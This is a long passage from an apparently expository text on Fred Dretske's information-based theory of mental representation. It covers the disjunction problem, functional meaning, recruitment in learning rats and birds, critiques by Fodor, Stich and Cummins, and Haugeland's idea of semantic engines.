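We would naturally say that the animal mistook a cow for a horse. But by both the 1981 definition, which requires a probability of 1, and mutual information, "horse or cow in the dark" fits the state better than "horse." If the state means that, it was true when the cow triggered it. Even with only one cow in the dark for every million horses, the either-or condition would still fit slightly better. This became known as the *disjunction problem*, after the philosophical term for an either-or statement. Whatever wrongly triggers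 a state can be counted as part of its meaning, so no error remains.

Fodor described the principle behind it as a kind of charity, which assigns to a symbol the content that "it correlates with best." He also found Dretske applying this principle to an imagined planet with two watery substances, ordinary H₂O and another called XYZ, where a person learns the concept of water entirely from XYZ. Dretske held that this person's concept covers both substances because H₂O would have triggered it too, even though H₂O never had.

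### The learning period

Dretske's defence in the 1981 book was that only the learning period determines content. During that period, teachers take care that the signals are strong enough to carry the relevant information. A state that forms under these conditions may later respond to poorer signals, and those responses can be false.

Suppose the animal is trained on 100 occasions, all in daylight, so none involves a cow in the dark. A horse is present on 20 of them, and the state is on for those 20 and no others. "Horse" then has a probability of 1 when the state is on, and its mutual information with the state is 0.72 bits. "Horse or cow in the dark" is true on exactly the same 20 occasions, so it has the same scores, and the training record gives no basis for choosing between them.

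Fodor objects that we must also consider what *would* have triggered the state during training. A cow in the dark triggers it after training, so presumably one would have triggered it during training if the animal had encountered one. Dretske cannot dismiss this case as merely hypothetical, because he had based information on laws rather than on counts of what happened to occur, and had relied on hypothetical samples in the case of H₂O and XYZ. So training connected the state to horses or cows in the dark, and the later response to a cow was correct.

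Fodor had two other objections to the learning period. He wrote that there is no moment when a person finishes learning to use a symbol and begins to use it "in earnest." He also objected that if only learned states can be false, innate states cannot be. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II* (1989) and the chapter that follows it, adds that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If we stipulate that only a period that produces a perfect indicator counts as learning, there may be no learning periods.

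The vague end of training is probably the easiest of these complaints to accept, since childhood has no exact end either. The complaint about the hypothetical cow is harder to answer, because it would defeat the defence even if training were flawless and ended at an exact moment.

Fodor considered replying on Dretske's behalf that if a cow in the dark had triggered the state during training, the teacher would have corrected the mistake, whereas she would have approved the response to a horse. This distinguishes the two cases, but it makes the state's content depend on what the teacher intends to reward, and the theory was supposed to explain intentionality without relying on another mind. The objection is fair when learning depends on a teacher, but an animal can also be corrected by consequences that no one intends. If it responds to a cow as it would to a horse, it may fail to get what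 it needs. Dretske's later notion of recruitment, in which learning gives a state control of a movement because of what the state indicates, uses such consequences.

### What a voltmeter is for

Another way to exclude the cow is to say that the state's content depends only on what triggers it in normal conditions, and that darkness is not normal. This would treat daylight as a channel condition. Engineers treat voltmeters similarly. If a voltmeter's terminals are corroded, it may read zero although there is a voltage across them. We call that reading wrong, rather than a correct indication that either there is no voltage or the terminals are corroded.

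According to Fodor, we are entitled to say this because we know what voltmeters are for. He contrasted them with a coin in someone's pocket, whose diameter varies with both the person's body temperature and the air temperature. If either temperature is constant, the diameter tracks the other. The coin isn't for measuring anything, so there is no reason to call one temperature its content and the other a background condition.

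Fodor drew the same lesson from Stampe's example of a tree stump whose rings represent the tree's age. Suppose that wood-boring insects produce some extra rings. These could be false representations of the tree's age, true signs of insects, or not tree rings at all. If someone had designed tree rings to record age, there would be a right answer. Otherwise, Fodor thought, the rings represent age only because observers are interested in it. He concluded that error requires a purpose, and hoped that biology would supply purposes that nobody had intended.

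He also accepted that if content depends on what causes a state when everything is working normally, then a state that arises in those circumstances must be true. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, counts this against such theories. She argues that objects may lack the properties that our colour experiences represent them as having. If so, people with healthy eyes in good light are all making the same mistake. Philosophers disagree about colour, but this possibility at least seems intelligible, and a theory of content should not rule it out in advance.

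### Functional meaning

Dretske himself relied more heavily on purposes in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation." The essay starts from a weaker relation than the informational content of 1981. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Dretske and Fodor, illustrates the difference with Dretske's doorbell example. A ringing doorbell means that somebody is at the door partly because squirrels and woodpeckers don't ring doorbells while looking for food. No law of nature prevents them from doing so, and if manufacturers began making doorbells out of nuts, the ringing might no longer mean that somebody is there. A sign of this kind, or *indicator*, needs a regular and lasting connection with some condition, but the connection doesn't have to be a law.

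Some things also have a *function to indicate*, a job of carrying certain information that they keep even when they fail at it. Dretske used this to define what he called *functional meaning*. Let d be the pointer of a fuel gauge and w the tank. The pointer's being in position G has the functional meaning that the tank is in condition F if

- the pointer has the function of indicating the condition of the tank, and
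- it performs this function partly by indicating, through being in position G, that the tank is in condition F.

A gauge stuck at "full" no longer indicates that the tank is full, but its position still has that functional meaning. Misrepresentation occurs when a state's functional meaning does not match the facts.

This definition allows a single state to be false, but it also makes the account depend on where the function comes from. People gave the gauge its function. Dretske needed a function that nobody had assigned, so he looked for one in living things.

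### The magnetic bacteria

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards magnetic north, so bacteria that swim north also swim down. This takes them away from the oxygen-rich surface water, which would kill them, and towards the sediment, where there is little oxygen. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere have their magnets the other way round and swim south, which also takes them down. A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. A bar magnet can also steer a northern bacterium up into water that kills it.

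Whether the bar magnet causes the bacterium to make an error depends on the function of the bacterium's internal state. On what Cummins calls the liberal reading, the function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, so the state would be wrong. Nobody designed the magnetosomes, so this error would not depend on anyone's intentions. On the conservative reading, the function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field around the bacterium. The magnet then causes no error, because the field really does point that way. The state could be wrong only if something interfered with the magnetosomes themselves, for instance by jamming them.

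Slater argues that Dretske's own approach favours the liberal reading. If the local magnetic field had not been a guide to oxygen-free water, there is no reason to think the mechanism would have evolved. The connection with oxygen therefore helps to explain why bacteria have magnetosomes, which the connection with magnetism alone does not explain.

Dretske had considered a similar argument about fruit flies. A fly's light receptor helps it reach humid places, because dark places tend to be humid. He was willing to say that the receptor has the function of getting the fly there. But the receptor can do this by indicating only how bright the light is, so it need not also have the function of indicating humidity. In the same way, the magnetosomes could have the function of keeping bacteria away from oxygen by indicating the direction of the magnetic field.

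Both descriptions fit the facts, and natural selection doesn't seem to settle which one gives the content. Dretske's argument also applies widely, since every sense organ works by responding to something close to it. He conceded that the bacteria have no clear capacity for misrepresentation.

*Getting it Wrong* (2025) argues that organisms of all kinds, including single cells, make mistakes, and that this does not require self-consciousness. A bacterium that swims into poisonous water has arguably made a mistake about what to do, even if none of its internal states was false. But Dretske was looking for errors in what a state represents, and he thought these required a more complicated creature.

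### Several routes to one object

The bacterium is a difficult case because it has only one way of detecting oxygen-free water. Its state depends on a *distal* condition (the distant one that matters to it) through a single *proximal* condition (the stimulation close at hand). Whenever the state indicates the distal condition, it also indicates the proximal one, so one can always say that the proximal condition is its content.

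Cummins explains Dretske's solution by adding a temperature sensor to the bacterium. Surface water is generally warmer, so temperature is another guide to oxygen. Suppose that an internal state R changes the bacterium's direction in response to either the magnetosomes or the temperature sensor. Either magnetism or temperature can trigger R, so R doesn't indicate anything definite about either one. Both routes have the water in common, and Dretske argued that R's function must be to indicate that.

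One could still take R to mean "magnetic change or temperature change." Dretske answered that learning makes the list of triggers open-ended. Through classical conditioning, an animal that avoids danger when it sees a bright light, for example, can learn to do the same when it hears a tone that regularly accompanies the light. It could later learn to respond to a smell, then a vibration. No fixed list of proximal stimuli therefore corresponds to the animal's internal state over its life. Dretske concluded that if the state has a constant function throughout, that function must be to indicate the distal condition that all these stimuli are signs of.

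This improves on the 1981 theory. It explains why a state can be about something in the world rather than the stimulation of a sense organ, and why that might be true of a rat but not of a bacterium. Later theories that use graded measures of information face the same problem of distance.

Slater, however, finds an ambiguity in the requirement that a function remain constant over time. An animal might be able to learn many new signs but live where only one stimulus ever triggers the state. If the triggers must actually have changed, nothing excludes this animal's constant proximal trigger as the state's content. If it is enough that they *could* have changed, Dretske needs to explain why, because he had let the doorbell's meaning depend on squirrels' actual habits, which could change too.

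She also objects that he made learning too successful. His argument assumes that each new stimulus that comes to trigger the state is a sign of the same distal condition. But real animals develop aversions to harmless foods that taste unfamiliar, and they keep avoiding things long after the danger has passed. Only what she calls a Perfect Learner would never acquire a misleading sign. Dretske might say that the new stimulus has been a reliable sign *in the animal's experience*. But if "experience" refers to how the animal represents its past, the explanation already assumes representation.

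Dretske no longer required indicators to be perfect, so a few misleading signs need not refute the account, but he did not say how reliable indicators had to be. Slater imagines a retired psychologist who trains pigeons to press doorbells and releases more and more of them into the neighbourhood. At some point a ring no longer indicates a visitor, but where that point lies seems to depend on how much a householder minds missing one, so indication again depends on somebody's interests, as it did with channel conditions.

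Experiments that Slater cites suggest that the 1981 definition was not a good guide to learning in any case. The psychologist Robert Rescorla tested whether rats had learned to fear a tone by checking whether it made them stop pressing a bar. For two groups of rats, the tone never occurred without an electric shock, but one group also received shocks without the tone. That group received more shocks altogether, yet the tone did not make them stop pressing the bar. The probability of a shock given the tone was 1 for both groups, so what the rats learned also depended on how often shocks came without the tone. Mutual information depends on all four combinations of tone and shock, so it is closer than a conditional probability to what matters in this kind of learning.

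### Mice, shrews and the remaining disjunction

Cummins accepts that Dretske has made progress on distance, but argues that functions contribute nothing to that progress. For Dretske, a state can have the function of indicating something only if it would vary with that thing in optimal conditions. He rules out magnetism as the content of R because temperature triggers R too, so R doesn't vary with magnetism. One could say all of this in terms of correlation without mentioning functions.

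The disjunction problem remains, as we would expect if correlation determines what a state means. Suppose that both mice and shrews trigger some state. Its function could be to indicate mice, or to indicate either mice or shrews. Requiring the state to vary with the right thing in optimal conditions doesn't help, because we would have to know which thing was right before we could say which conditions were optimal. The same problem arises for the animal that responded to a cow in the dark. If it recognizes horses by sight, sound and smell, its state is not about a particular look or smell. But the state could still be about "a horse or a cow in the dark", which is just as far away as a horse and which the animal could also detect in several ways.

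By 1987 Fodor had proposed a solution that used neither learning nor functions. He argued that shrews trigger thoughts of mice only because mice do. If a person learned to tell them apart, mice would still trigger the thought and shrews would not, so the connection with shrews depends on the connection with mice, not the other way round. Cummins replies that we get this asymmetry only if we imagine different changes in the two cases. Both animals trigger the thought by looking mousy. If looking mousy no longer triggered it, both connections would fail. If either animal stopped looking mousy, only its own connection would fail.

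According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, there is no generally accepted way to separate the causes that determine content from other causes, and attempts to do so tend to presuppose some kind of meaning. Dretske's most promising way out was to find a source of functions other than correlation. Mistaking a cow for a horse can have consequences that recognizing a horse does not, and those consequences might explain why an animal's state controls its behaviour as it does.

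## The mind as an information-driven control system, 1984 to 1988

Dretske looked for natural functions in the way internal states control behaviour. He had already sketched this approach in a short conference paper, *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984). There he described an organism's cognitive system as "an information-driven control system", a mechanism that starts, adjusts and sometimes suppresses behaviour so that the organism gets what it needs. To do this, it must respond to information about the organism's surroundings.

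Dretske wanted to know how much of perception, knowledge and belief he could explain using parts no more complex than a dashboard instrument. He defined a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate, through its states, the condition of something else. A tachometer qualifies because its readings indicate how fast an engine is turning. A doorbell qualifies because it indicates whether the button is down, and a nerve cell can qualify because it fires when there is an edge at a certain place and angle in the light reaching the eye.

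Dretske asked three questions about any representation in a system that controls something:

- What does it represent? A fuel gauge represents the amount of petrol in a tank.
- How does it represent that thing? The gauge may represent the tank as almost empty.
- Does the way it represents the thing help to control what the system does?

The first two questions can have different answers. A blurred, distant photograph may be a picture of a black horse and yet show only a spot. Someone who runs away from a bush, taking it for a crouching animal, has an internal representation *of* a bush that represents it *as* an animal. This distinction helps describe the animal in the previous section that mistook a cow for a horse, but it doesn't explain why the animal's state represents the cow as a horse rather than as either a horse or a cow in the dark.

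To explain the third question, Dretske imagined using a picture of a black horse to cover a hole in a wall. A picture of a white cow would do equally well, so what the picture represents makes no difference to how well it covers the hole. By contrast, he required cognitive representations to affect behaviour through the properties that determine what they represent.

His main example was a wolf that pursues one sick caribou at the edge of a herd and ignores thousands of healthy ones. He left open exactly how the wolf represents its prey, but argued that it must have some way of representing caribou that in practice picks out the defenceless ones, or we could not explain its choice. Similarly, we could not explain how a thermostat controls a furnace if it could not represent the room as too warm or too cold.

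This comparison places the wolf in the same category as the thermostat. Dretske conceded that there might be more to cognition than information-driven control, since the part of the nervous system that regulates involuntary functions is also a control mechanism. The comparison also raises a harder problem, which he took up in *Explaining Behavior: Reasons in a World of Causes* (1988). The metal strip in a thermostat bends because the room is warm, and the bending opens or closes a circuit. Once we know this, saying that the strip *represents* the temperature seems to add nothing to the explanation.

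### Two questions about one movement

In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) recount how Dretske introduced the problem. He goes to the kitchen because he is thirsty and thinks there is still a beer in the fridge. But muscles carry him there, nerve impulses make the muscles contract, and biologists may one day trace this whole sequence. It is then unclear what is left for his belief about the beer to explain.

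Dretske's answer depends on distinguishing behaviour from movement. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the rat has done nothing. When the rat lifts its own paw, the cause of the movement is inside the rat. Dretske therefore defined behaviour as a process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M. The movement is only part of the behaviour.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that ordinary language has separate questions for the event and the process. "Why did my arm move?" is about the event, and a physiologist can answer it. "Why did I move my arm?" is about the process, and on Dretske's view it amounts to asking why C causes M.

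A process like this has two sorts of cause. In an example from Dretske's later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming that give mouse movements this effect are the *structuring causes*. In Lockery and Stich's example, a friend's garage door suddenly opens on a warm day. The heat has bent a strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit that runs the door's motor. Someone who knows this may still wonder why the thermostat controls a garage door at all. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke.

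Whether something is a structuring cause depends on the effect we are explaining. Ludwig notes that when someone wires a thermostat to a heater, their movements are a structuring cause of the heater's coming on next winter, but a triggering cause of the connection between the two. So structuring causes are ordinary earlier events that set up a condition the later effect needs.

Dretske proposed that reasons are structuring causes. Biologists can explain how a light in a rat's cage triggers a paw movement, but this leaves open why the rat's nervous system links the light to that movement. If the meaning of an internal state helped produce this link, it helps explain what the rat does without competing with the biological explanation.

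### Who gives a state its function?

In a garage, a person with beliefs and wishes did the wiring, so the explanation assumes the very thing that Dretske wanted to explain. He needed to separate functions that people assign from functions that arise without them. *Explaining Behavior* sorts representational systems into three types on this basis, which *The Nature of Consciousness* summarizes:

| Type | Do its elements indicate anything by themselves? | Where their functions come from | Examples |
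|---|---|---|---|
| I | No | People | Maps, codes |
| II | Yes | People | Gauges |
| III | Yes | The system itself | Animals' internal states |

The blue ink on a map belongs to Type I, since it lines up with the lakes only because a map-maker puts it in the right places. A fuel gauge belongs to Type II, since its pointer depends on the petrol whether or not anyone reads it. But the pointer also depends on the current in a wire, and people decided that the gauge's function was to measure petrol rather than current. Type III systems would get their functions without any such decision.

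Only the third type is useful to a naturalist. The magnetic bacteria had been an unclear case, and in 1988 Dretske looked instead at what happens during the life of a single animal.

### How a state comes to have a job

His standard example is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which an experimenter can reward an animal for pressing a bar. Pressing the bar delivers food only when a light is on. Stich works through the example in *Building Belief* (1990) and in his earlier paper with Lockery.

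Before training, the rat has some perceptual state, C, that occurs when the light is on. C therefore indicates the light, but it does not affect whether the rat presses the bar. Eventually the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on and gets food. When it presses with the light off, it gets nothing. With repetition, C gradually comes to cause pressing, so the rat presses when it sees the light.

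Many other states occur in the rat during training, but C gains control of the movement because it correlates with the light, the condition in which pressing the bar produces food. A state that indicated footsteps in the corridor would not have gained control, since pressing the bar at the sound of footsteps would have produced food only by luck. So C causes pressing in this rat partly because it indicated the light.

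Dretske called this process *recruitment*. He held that when learning gives C control of a movement because of what C indicates, C acquires the function of indicating it. From then on C represents the light as being on, which he described as "a genuine meaning". If a fault in the rat's eye sets C off in the dark, C carries no information about the light and the rat presses in vain. But C still has the function it acquired in training, so it misrepresents the light as being on. A gauge stuck at "full" is wrong in the same way, except that people gave the gauge its function.

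Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, condenses Dretske's account into three conditions. Internal states of some type must correlate with a feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output when it is in those states, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. Butlin's example is a bird that tries pecking at various things, finds red pellets palatable and learns to eat them selectively. The third condition is the hardest to meet. If food had dropped into the rat's box at random, the rat might still have got into the habit of pressing when the light was on. But the light would have had nothing to do with the food, so C being a guide to something useful would not explain why the habit formed.

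Dretske counted a recruited state as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one. He took from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are maps by which we steer. The maps in his 1981 book got their meaning from the people who drew them. In 1988, he held that an internal state becomes a map, and gets its meaning, only when the animal starts to steer by the information the state carries. According to Lockery and Stich, he thought a rat's belief about a light differed from his own belief about the beer mainly in that people have many more beliefs, in much richer networks.

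He gave a numerical model of such a learner in his 1994 paper. Critics have objected that what C indicated during training explains the link, and that the meaning C acquires as a result comes too late to explain anything.

### Wanting something

Food trains an animal only if the animal has a use for it. Recruitment requires some results to strengthen links between indicators and movements, and Dretske used this requirement to account for desire. As Ludwig explains, Dretske identified a "pure desire" for a result R with the tendency for such links to form when a movement leads to R. In this sense, the rat wants food because getting food makes it more likely to repeat what it just did in the same conditions.

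The belief and the desire therefore get their contents from different parts of the same history. C is about the light because it indicated the light, and the desire is for food because food strengthened the link. Both belong in the structuring explanation, which is that the rat presses when the light comes on because C indicated the light and because pressing while it was on brought the rat something it wanted.

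Treating desire as a tendency also avoids a difficulty with the 1943 feedback model, in which the goal had to supply an input to the system. A hungry rat has the tendency to repeat whatever brings food even when no food is nearby. So a rat can want food that isn't there, just as Dretske could want a beer that somebody else had already drunk.

### Recruitment in a sea slug

Lockery and Stich looked for evidence on whether anything in a nervous system works this way, which is partly an empirical question. In 1989 neurobiologists knew little about how animals learn from rewards for their own movements. They knew more about the kind of learning Pavlov studied, in which a stimulus such as a bell regularly comes before food or a shock, regardless of what the animal does.

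The best evidence came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that draws in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Each of more than 20 sensory neurons responds to touch on a particular region of the siphon and connects directly to motor neurons that withdraw the gill. Experimenters paired activity in one sensory neuron with an electric shock to the tail. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger gill response, while a neuron whose activity they had not paired with the shock showed no such change. Later studies located the change at the connection between the sensory and motor neurons.

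This looks much like recruitment. Several indicators are available, each for touch in a different place, and the shock determines which of them gets more control over the gill. Unlike a newly installed thermostat, the neurons were already connected, and learning only strengthened one of those connections. Lockery and Stich thought this did not matter, because Dretske only needs to explain why one indicator rather than another gained control.

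The evidence is still incomplete. The slug's movements neither caused nor prevented the shocks, so the experiment does not show an animal learning which movements benefit it. The neuron's firing also affects the connection because it coincides with the shock. The fact that the firing indicates a touch matters only indirectly, because it explains why the firing and the shock coincide when touches in one place precede shocks.

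### Thermostats, moths and a plant

Recruitment gave Dretske a way to separate the wolf from the thermostat, which he had treated alike in 1984. The strip in a thermostat controls the furnace because it indicates the temperature, but only because an engineer knew what it indicates and wired it up for that reason. The rat needs no such engineer, because the change happens inside the rat as a result of what it does. An experimenter arranges the food and the light, but in the wild the same change can happen without one.

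Instinct is a harder case, because it involves no engineer either. Some night-flying moths have ears that respond to the calls of bats, and they swerve or dive when they hear them. An internal state that indicates bats causes this useful movement, and moths probably have this wiring because their ancestors' survival depended on it. Dretske nevertheless denied that an insect with such instincts acts for reasons. A moth's genes produce the wiring, and would do so even if there were no longer any bats. The fact that the state indicates bats had no effect on how this particular moth came to be wired that way.

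The argument relies on a distinction between explaining a population and explaining an individual. If a choir admits only people who can sing very high notes, its admissions policy explains why the choir is full of sopranos, but not why any one of them has a high voice. Similarly, natural selection explains why there are so many moths that dive at the sound of a bat, but a particular moth dives because of its genes and development.

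Dretske used the example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. As Butlin notes, the plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and helps to cause the change. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes Dretske's complaint, from a 1999 paper, about botanists who write that the plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske replied that the plants would change colour whether or not this attracted pollinators. He held that "the thinking must explain the doing", so purposeful action requires thought that controls the behaviour.

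As Bauer points out, Dretske accepted elsewhere that natural processes can give a state the function of representing something. These views are consistent because his theory distinguishes having a function from acting for a reason. A moth's ear could have the function of indicating bats even if a belief that a bat is nearby doesn't explain why the moth dives.

Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it was unclear why learning could establish the right kind of link when evolution or design could not. Butlin considers the reply that plants and simple artefacts would otherwise count as agents, and finds it unsatisfying. The reply is rather circular. Dretske's distinction between populations and individuals is a better reply, though it is less sharp than it looks. A moth has the genes it has because its parents survived long enough to breed, and they may have survived because their ears indicated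 bats. The rat differs because its *own* internal state indicated something, and this changed the rat. The rat can learn to stop pressing if pressing is no longer rewarded, whereas a gilia cannot learn to stop changing colour.

The wolf's status is now less certain than it was in 1984. If wolves have to learn by hunting that a limping caribou is easier to catch, a wolf's internal state has been recruited and the wolf chases its prey for a reason. If a young wolf chases limping animals from the start, its behaviour is more like the moth's.

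### What does the rat believe?

Recruitment was also supposed to determine what a state means. An indicator normally indicates many things, and Dretske held that it comes to represent the one whose indication explains why the indicator controls the movement. Stich doubted that this settles what the state means, and used the wiring of the Skinner box to show why. When the experimenter closes switch A, the light turns on and a second switch, B, closes, connecting the bar to the food dispenser. C then indicates that the light is on, but also that A is closed, that B is closed, that pressing the bar will produce food and that the laboratory has electricity.

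Stich thought it fairly clear that C's function is not to indicate the electricity supply, and mutual information gives one reason. Suppose that over 100 moments of training, the light was on for half of them, C always matched it, and the power failed at one of the moments when the light was off. The power was certainly on whenever C was on, so C meets the 1981 requirement of a probability of 1. But because the power was almost always on anyway, the mutual information between it and C is only 0.01 bits, compared with 1 bit between C and the light.

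The switches are more of a problem because they open and close together with the light. Each of them therefore also shares 1 bit with C, as does the fact that pressing will produce food, so no measure of correlation can determine which of these C is about. Asking what explains the learning does not clearly settle the question either. If the experimenter disconnected B from the dispenser, the light would come on as before, but pressing would bring no food and the rat would not learn to press. That suggests that C is about whether pressing will work. But if the experimenter used a tone instead of the light, the rat would learn using some other internal state. C gained control, rather than a state concerned with hearing, because C indicated the light. "C controls pressing because of what it indicates" therefore seems true whether C is about the light or about whether pressing will work.

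The same difficulty arises in Dretske's butterfly example, where it affects what counts as an error. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they eat, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack the substance, and birds that have learned to avoid monarchs avoid them too. Suppose 20 butterflies trigger the relevant state in a bird as it learns: 14 foul-tasting monarchs, 2 harmless monarchs and 4 viceroys.

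| Candidate content | Probability when the state is on |
|---|---|
| Foul-tasting monarch | 0.7 |
| Monarch | 0.8 |
| Monarch or viceroy | 1 |

Whether the bird can be mistaken depends on how strict a relation indication is. Ludwig takes it to require a probability of 1, given certain fixed background conditions. On that reading the state indicates only "monarch or viceroy", so it cannot have been recruited for indicating monarchs, and the bird makes no mistake when it avoids a viceroy. Lockery and Stich take indication to be a strong correlation, which would let the state indicate all three candidates. The bird can then be wrong, but the theory needs a further way to determine which candidate the state represents.

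Since only the foul-tasting monarchs punished the bird, Lockery and Stich infer that Dretske must say the bird's state represents only these, which they find implausible. By the same reasoning, if pressing the bar when the light is on produces food only some of the time, the rat's state would represent only the flashes on which food was available, although the rat cannot tell these from the others and presses for all of them. Dretske could reply that the rat misrepresents the remaining flashes as ones that will bring food. But it seems more natural to say that the rat recognizes the light correctly every time and is sometimes unlucky.

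Dretske's account works better for a bird that learned in a habitat without viceroys. By 1988 he held that an indicator needs to be reliable only in an animal's natural habitat or somewhere similar. In this bird's habitat, its state indicates monarchs, and if it later meets a viceroy somewhere else, it mistakes the viceroy for a monarch. This gives Dretske an answer to Fodor, who had objected that a cow in the dark would have triggered the animal's state during training. A viceroy would have triggered the bird's state too, but there were none where it learned. The animal's surroundings determine which possibilities count, so no observer has to choose the channel conditions.

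But habitats do not have sharp edges. Stich imagines a species of bird that lives all across an American state. Monarchs live everywhere in the state, while viceroys are common at one end and gradually become rarer until there are none at the other. He argues that somewhere in between, there is no principled way to say whether the birds' internal states indicate monarchs or "monarchs or viceroys". A theory of meaning may be acceptable despite some borderline cases, since the cases at the two ends remain clear. A more troubling problem is that even where there are no viceroys, "monarch" and "butterfly that looks like a monarch" apply to exactly the same insects, and recruitment gives no obvious reason to prefer either description.

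Human beliefs are more precise than this. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but did not believe this of his mother, although they were the same woman. A man can believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to tell diamonds from fakes, so he may have no internal state that indicates diamonds. Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske had given a poor model of human belief but a promising way to explain animal behaviour. To explain why one hungry bird avoids viceroys while another of the same species eats them, one would have to know what had happened to each bird and what its internal states had indicated at the time, even if one had a complete description of their neurons.

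## Mutual information and the semantic engine, 1994

Anyone with a complete description of a bird's neurons and sensory input could in principle predict its next peck without knowing what any of its internal states meant. The puzzle of what meaning contributes to behavior is clearer in computers, because the people who build them know how they work. A computer responds to the form of its symbols, such as a pattern of voltages, and would respond the same way if the symbols meant something else or nothing at all. Their meaning therefore seems to have no effect on what the computer does.

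### The two lives of a symbol

In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) treated this feature of computers as an inspiration for cognitive science rather than a defect. Whether someone has applied a rule of reasoning correctly depends on what the thoughts involved mean. Explaining reasoning therefore seemed to require a homunculus, a little person in the head who understands the thoughts and applies the rules, and whose own thinking would also need explaining.

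Computers seemed to avoid this problem because they are, in Haugeland's terms, automatic formal systems. A formal system is like a game with rules for moving tokens. In peg solitaire, for example, a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg. The colour and price of the pegs make no difference, and neither does anything outside the game. One can treat algebra the same way, as a game of writing new formulas according to rules about the shapes of the old ones.

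Haugeland wrote that the tokens of such a system can be both meaningless markers and symbols that stand for things such as numbers. The rules of algebra connect these two roles because they preserve truth. Anyone who starts with true formulas and follows the rules will write only true ones, even without understanding them. A machine can follow rules about shapes, so it can produce truths without access to meaning. Haugeland concluded that if one takes care of the syntax, the semantics "will take care of itself". He called such a machine a semantic engine and credited the term to Dennett.

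This explains how a machine's behaviour can fit what its symbols mean, but not how their meaning could affect its behaviour. Haugeland imagined a machine that prints strings such as "84−1×5=", which are gibberish as ordinary arithmetic. It uses fifteen symbols, and there are over a trillion ways to shuffle their usual meanings. In one of them, "8" still means eight, but "4" means minus, "−" means four, "1" means equals, "×" means three, "5" means plus and "=" means one. The string then reads 8 − 4 = 3 + 1, and the machine's other outputs are also true.

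Haugeland thought this interpretation was better than the others, partly because it supports predictions. If the machine has printed "7401", someone with the key can read it as "9 − 6 =" and predict that the next symbol will be the one for three, though the machine would print the same strings if nobody had found the key. He applied a similar standard to perception. If a token regularly appears in a system when a rabbit runs past, it would be a mistake to interpret the token as a report of a flaming giraffe. In both cases, a regular connection between the tokens and the world gives an interpreter a reason to prefer one reading.

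Dretske wanted meaning to do more than this. Philosophie.ch's bibliography *Fred I. Dretske* lists several papers on the question, including "The Explanatory Role of Content" (1988) and "Does Meaning Matter?" (1990). *It Is What You Think* quotes a comparison he made in 1990 between beliefs and bricks. The fact that a brick was made in Hoboken is irrelevant to why it broke a window. The worry is that being a belief is just as irrelevant to what a belief makes someone do.

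In another passage, which Beckermann quotes, Dretske discusses a dog that can detect marijuana. A neurological condition in the dog means, in one sense, that marijuana is present, and the condition can make the dog's tail move. Dretske denies that this meaning explains the movement. On his theory of recruitment, the meaning would help explain the movement only if the dog had learned the response because the condition indicated marijuana.

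### How a correlation could explain a movement

*Comorbidity and Anticomorbidity*, a work on developmental disorders, quotes a more demanding definition of "semantic engine" in its discussion of Dretske. Explaining what such an engine does requires mentioning the meaning of the information its internal events carry, not just the events themselves. A calculator is a semantic engine in Haugeland's sense but not in this one. According to the quotation, systems that can learn do qualify and are "in this sense and to this extent, minded".

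In *The explanatory role of information* (1994), published in a Royal Society journal issue on artificial intelligence and the mind, Dretske treated the mind as an information-driven control system. He argued that this view requires defining information by something measurable, in a way that gives meaning a role in explaining behaviour. He thought mutual information could provide such a definition. The statistical correlations between a system's internal states and the external conditions they carry information about would then causally explain some of what the system does. The journal printed a discussion with the paper, and a library catalogue lists Dennett, L. J. Cohen, R. Chrisley, A. Clark and Y. Wilks as contributors alongside Dretske.

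The claim that a correlation can be a cause is more plausible if the correlation is part of a structuring cause, which explains how the system came to be wired as it is. Otherwise the claim may seem strange, because a correlation holds over many occasions rather than during a single peck, and it cannot physically act on a neuron.

A simple model of a learning bird shows how this could happen. The numbers are illustrative and not Dretske's. Food is present half the time. The bird has an internal state A that matches the presence of food 90% of the time, like the food detector in the earlier example, and a state B that is unrelated to food. The reward for pecking is +1 if there is food and −1 if there is not.

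Each state has a connection to pecking, with a weight, w, that starts at 0. A positive weight means that the state promotes pecking, and a negative weight means that it inhibits pecking. During training the bird tries pecking on every occasion. After each peck, the weight of any state that was on changes by the rule

w ← w + 0.1(r − w),

where r is the payoff of that peck. The weight moves a tenth of the way from its old value towards the latest payoff.

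When A is on, there is food 90% of the time, so the average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The expected weight after n trials with A on is therefore

0.8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This gives a weight of 0.08 after one trial, 0.33 after five and 0.52 after ten, gradually approaching 0.8. When B is on, there is food half the time, so the average payoff is 0 and the expected weight stays at 0.

These are averages over many birds. After ten trials, the standard deviation is about 0.13 for A's weight and 0.22 for B's, so quite a few birds will temporarily tend to peck when B is on. That tendency is due to luck, and Dretske would not count it as recruitment, because B did not indicate anything useful.

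Suppose we change only the correlation. A has the same physical make-up and the same connection to pecking, and it comes on just as often, but we scatter the food so that A matches it only half the time. A's expected weight is then 0 instead of 0.52. So the correlation affects how the bird becomes wired, which affects when it pecks.

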